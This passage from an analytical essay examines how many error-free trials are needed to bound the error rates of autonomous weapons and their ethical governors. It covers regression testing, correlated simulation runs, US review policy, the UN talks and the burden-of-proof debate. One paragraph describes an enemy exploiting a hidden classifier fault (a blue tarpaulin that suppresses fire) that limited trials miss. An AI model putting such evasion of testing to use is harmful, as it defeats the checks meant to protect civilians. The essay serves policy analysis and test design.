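| Upper bound on the error rate | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
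|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

A weapon with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 still has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. If manufacturers submitted 20 such weapons, one would pass on average. Passing also doesn't show that the error rate is low enough to justify use. At 1 in 1,000, an army that used the weapon 20,000 times would expect 20 grave errors.

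Only trials in which an error could have occurred count towards the bound on its rate. If a soldier surrenders in 150 of the 3,000 trials, the bound on the rate of attacking people who surrender is 3/150, or 2%.

### When a clean record no longer applies

The bound applies only to the version of the weapon that was tested, in the mixture of conditions that testers chose. Suppose a governor errs in 1 in 10,000 cases in open desert and 1 in 100 in towns. If testers run 2,970 trials in the desert and 30 in towns, the governor has about a 55% chance of passing all 3,000. The bound of 1 in 1,000 would be correct for that mixture, in which the average error rate is about 1 in 5,000. But an army that used the weapon in a town would see errors at ten times the bound.

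An enemy can deliberately push the error rate above the bound. Suppose a drone wrongly holds fire whenever a truck carries a blue tarpaulin, and one truck in 10,000 does. There is a 74% chance that 3,000 trials won't reveal the fault. An enemy who discovers it can put a blue tarpaulin on every truck, which raises the rate of false suppression to 100%.

A software update can accidentally make a system worse in ways that trials of the old version can't reveal. For example, a retrained classifier may recognise trucks better and ambulances worse. Testers can rerun the old scenes on the new software, which is called regression testing, but this detects a lost ability only if one of those scenes requires it.

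*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, which applies just war theory to weapons development, recommends testing a weapon throughout its life and repeating some tests whenever it moves to a new environment. Someone must also decide when a weapon has changed so much that it counts as a new one and needs a new round of tests. Under the 3/*n* rule, a new weapon starts again with *n* = 0, so tests of the earlier version no longer count.

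Simulation makes 3,000 runs cheap, but variants of the same scene are not independent, because a governor that handles one correctly will probably handle the others too. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of trials:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

Here *m* is the number of variants of each scene, and *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes, from 0 if the outcomes are independent to 1 if they always match. With 30 scenes, 100 variants of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs provide as much information as about 59 independent trials, so the bound rises from 0.1% to about 5%.

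This formula is only a rough guide for a record with no errors, and testers can't calculate *ρ* from such a record because every result is the same. They would have to estimate it from earlier versions that failed, or from how close each decision came to a limit.

A military could gather evidence from real use by extending a weapon's freedom gradually. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* quotes a comparison with medical residents, whose hospitals let them do riskier work unsupervised as they gain experience. A weapon might begin by defending a ship from missiles, with an operator approving each shot. Whenever the operator stopped a bad shot, testers would have to count it as the weapon's error. Otherwise, the record would show only how well the weapon and operator performed together, and it couldn't justify removing the operator.

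### Weapon reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether a new weapon's use would break international law in some or all circumstances. It doesn't specify an error rate, a number of trials or a test method, so a reviewer could approve a governor after 300 error-free trials or require 30,000. States don't have to publish their findings, so outsiders might never know how much testing a reviewer required.

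The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy. It discloses its review process but not its reviews of particular weapons, according to *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*.

The wording of Article 36 dates from 1977, but the Pentagon has recently sped up some of its own reviews. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum on counter-drone weapons that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. Under the memorandum, lawyers should complete their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk.

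The second rule is reasonable if officials interpret "material change" broadly. Repeating a review of the same weapon in the same conditions wastes time, but a software update, a new place or a new enemy tactic can make the old trials irrelevant. The 10-day limit leaves lawyers little time to request further trials, so they will mostly depend on whatever evidence the developers provide. The memorandum covers only counter-drone systems, which mostly threaten people through falling debris or by hitting the wrong aircraft. The same deadlines would be much more dangerous for a weapon that attacks people.

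### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, better known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version on 25 January 2023. It requires developers to test weapons in realistic conditions, including against enemies who adapt, and to test them again after changes, but it sets no maximum error rate. It also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force.

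Autonomous weapons also need a special review by senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Some systems are exempt, such as guns that defend a crewed ship under an operator's supervision. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official at the time, told Breaking Defense (2023) that a working group assembles the information for the review and the senior officials make the decision. The officials rely on that information, so if the group reports 3,000 simulated runs without mentioning that they came from 30 scenes, the officials could approve a weapon on far weaker evidence than they think they have.

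On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper on software in weapons from the think tank CSIS. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, one of the order's aims is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week after the order, Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision compressed testing or limited human judgement. Faster approval need not mean weaker evidence, since automated testing can save months. But if a deadline leaves time for only 300 independent trials, those trials can't support a bound of 1 in 1,000.

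The Pentagon has also changed its doctrine on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers a revision approved in April 2026 that describes a future in which AI starts actions while humans monitor them. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but contains none. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If forces begin to work as the doctrine describes, trials in which an operator starts every attack will no longer match how they use the weapon. Testers would then need new trials with operators who only monitor, a role in which the Patriot's crews struggled.

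### The UN talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. At its latest review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, governments gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which the UN Secretary-General had wanted them to conclude by the end of 2026.

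About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. The expert group had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), and work over the next two years can start from those elements.

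The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The first ban would need a test standard, because governments would have to agree on how predictable a weapon must be. The second wouldn't need one, because it would outlaw a drone built to attack groups of soldiers, like the one in the cemetery demonstration, however many trials its governor had passed.

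### Whether anyone can run enough trials

DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office, states in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* to Congress (2026) that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible". It wants simulations to fill some of the gaps, provided that testers continually compare the simulations' predictions with physical tests. It also calls for sustained investment in test facilities and a workforce that can keep up with autonomy and AI.

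If a test range can stage 10 live trials a day, 3,000 trials take 300 working days. If developers update the software every month, testers have about 20 working days with each version. That is enough time for 200 trials, which give a bound of 1.5%, or 15 times the target of 1 in 1,000.

DOT&E hopes to get more from scarce trials by designing them statistically and combining data from contractors' tests, government tests and early use in the field. This can help considerably, because a well-planned set of trials covers more combinations of light, weather and terrain than a haphazard one. But testers can't simply add up the totals, because a contractor's 2,000 trials of last year's software in good weather don't reduce the number that this year's version needs in fog.

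In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff roughly in half, to about 46 people. That leaves fewer independent experts to check whether trials were realistic and whether the results support the conclusions. The cut doesn't halve the number of trials, because the armed services carry out most of them.

Congress may also let the users of autonomous weapons do more of their own testing. A Senate bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command would understand the weapons well, but it would also want them in service. An outside team should therefore choose at least some of the command's test scenarios and publish how many trials each version completed.

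### Better than whom?

Testing Arkin's standard, that machines should obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, can take thousands of trials. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack civilians in 1% of difficult scenes, and the machine does so in 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need to run the soldiers and the machine through about 4,700 scenes each. With only 500 each, the soldiers would be expected to make five errors and the machine 2.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

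*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that the fair comparison is between people using autonomous weapons and people using ordinary ones, rather than directly between a machine and a human. It treats reliability as a property of a weapon together with its task, its users and its setting. A rifle, for example, has no single rate of jamming, because it jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and a trained marine who keeps sand out of it will have less trouble than a novice.

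Testers could run a better trial by giving the same missions to two groups of crews, one with the governed drone and one with a drone they fly themselves, and comparing how many civilians each group kills. The result would include the effects of training, maintenance and crews trusting the governor too much, which a test of the software alone would miss. These effects are also a reason to distrust any single readiness score.

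Evidence for one combination of users and setting doesn't automatically cover another. With five settings and four levels of crew training, showing that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 for each of the 20 combinations would take 60,000 trials without a failure. Testers could reduce this number by assuming that some combinations behave alike, but they would need evidence for that too.

The same view could also let manufacturers blame users for every failure. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* uses the example of missiles that home in on the strongest radio source and can't distinguish military sources from civilian ones. It argues that if a commander fires one into an area that contains both, the missile behaves predictably and the commander is negligent. Blaming the user is fair when the manufacturer has stated the limits clearly, but not if a governor failed in fog and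 the manual said only to avoid "adverse conditions".

### Who has to prove what

The decision to use a weapon can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a governor has completed 300 trials without an error. Its error rate could be anything from zero to about 1%, so the trials are too few to establish whether the rate is above or below 1 in 1,000. The weapon therefore stays in storage if its developers must show that the rate is below that threshold, but goes into service if its critics must show that the rate is above it.

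The philosopher Maciek Zając (2024), in *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, divides the burden of proof between the two sides. Opponents of a universal ban must show, through rigorous tests in realistic conditions, that each design can comply with the laws of war. Supporters of a ban must prove their other objections, such as the claim that autonomous weapons violate human dignity.

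Zając concedes that many weapons built with machine learning will probably fail proper tests, and that for a time perhaps none will pass. He expects armed forces and manufacturers to respond by pressing for lower requirements. The American push for faster approval makes his warning more urgent, though it isn't known to be a response to failed tests.

However, he thinks the claim that every autonomous weapon must break the law is easy to refute. His counterexample is an uncrewed fighter that attacks only aircraft inside a zone closed to civilian traffic. Crews in modern long-range air combat have no practical way to surrender except by bailing out, so he argues that every enemy aircraft in the zone is a lawful target.

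One lawful design refutes a claim that every design is unlawful, and this one seems plausible. But being lawful wouldn't make the weapon safe to use. A lost airliner could enter the zone, and the Patriot shootdowns show that a weapon can hit friendly aircraft in airspace full of military traffic. The example also leaves out the farmers, surrendering soldiers and crowded streets that make a governor's task hard.

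Zając bases the other half of the burden on a government's duty to protect its citizens. Telling Ukraine, Taiwan or South Korea to give up a powerful weapon means asking their people to accept a serious risk, so the reasons must be equally serious. He assumes that autonomous weapons would bring a large military advantage, at least comparable to that of drones. Trials should measure that advantage for a weapon with a governor. If the governor wrongly refuses half of the weapon's lawful strikes, the advantage may be small, and giving up the weapon would then expose citizens to much less risk.

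### Objections that trials cannot settle

Some people would reject autonomous weapons whatever the trials showed. One of their arguments is that governors reduce moral judgement to calculation, as when the 2009 prototype looks up the permitted damage in a table. Three thousand clean trials would show that the governor's answers matched those of military lawyers, but that couldn't persuade someone who believes a person must make each judgement.

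Zając replies that an attack which follows the laws of war already respects enemy soldiers as much as anyone can while fighting them. If the objection is that a machine can't show mercy, he answers that sparing an enemy who is still fighting puts other people in danger. He also wants critics to use standards that apply to every kind of weapon. Nobody asks whether soldiers can use artillery honourably, he might say, so it is unfair to ask this about drones. (Arkin and colleagues include honour among the optional letters in their readiness levels, so some of the governor's supporters do think the question is worth asking.)

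His reply is strong against the idea that soldiers have a right to a fair fight, which no army recognises, but weaker against the objection about judgement. An artillery crew fires at a target that a person chose, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the target itself. Because that role is new for a weapon, a different standard may be appropriate.

Another objection is that governors make unacceptable weapons look respectable. Sharkey and Suchman come close to this objection when they complain about the word "ethical", because a minister can defend an "ethically governed" drone more easily than a "killer robot". Suppose a governor halves wrongful deaths from two per 100 missions to one, and its good reputation leads an army to fly 500 missions instead of 100. Expected wrongful deaths rise from two to five. But if the extra missions replace bombing raids that would have killed 20 people, the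 governor has still saved lives. Trials can estimate deaths per mission, but not how many missions a government will order or what they will replace.

*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* warns that if one country's weapons seem to offer a decisive advantage, rival states may deploy their own without proper testing. Even a well-tested governor could therefore lead other states to deploy badly tested weapons. The paper suggests that states publish general information about how they test, so that each has less reason to fear that the others are testing too little.

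Supporters of governors can reply that weapons without them may be worse. For example, a governor with an accurate map could stop the Harpy from attacking a radar on a school roof. This is a good argument for adding governors to weapons that armed forces already have or will certainly buy, but a poor one for approving a weapon that a government would otherwise have rejected, because the alternative is then no autonomous weapon.

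The treaty the Red Cross wants would ban weapons designed to hunt people, even if they had a governor. Governments could still require a tested governor as one of the restrictions on weapons that remained lawful, such as those that intercept missiles.
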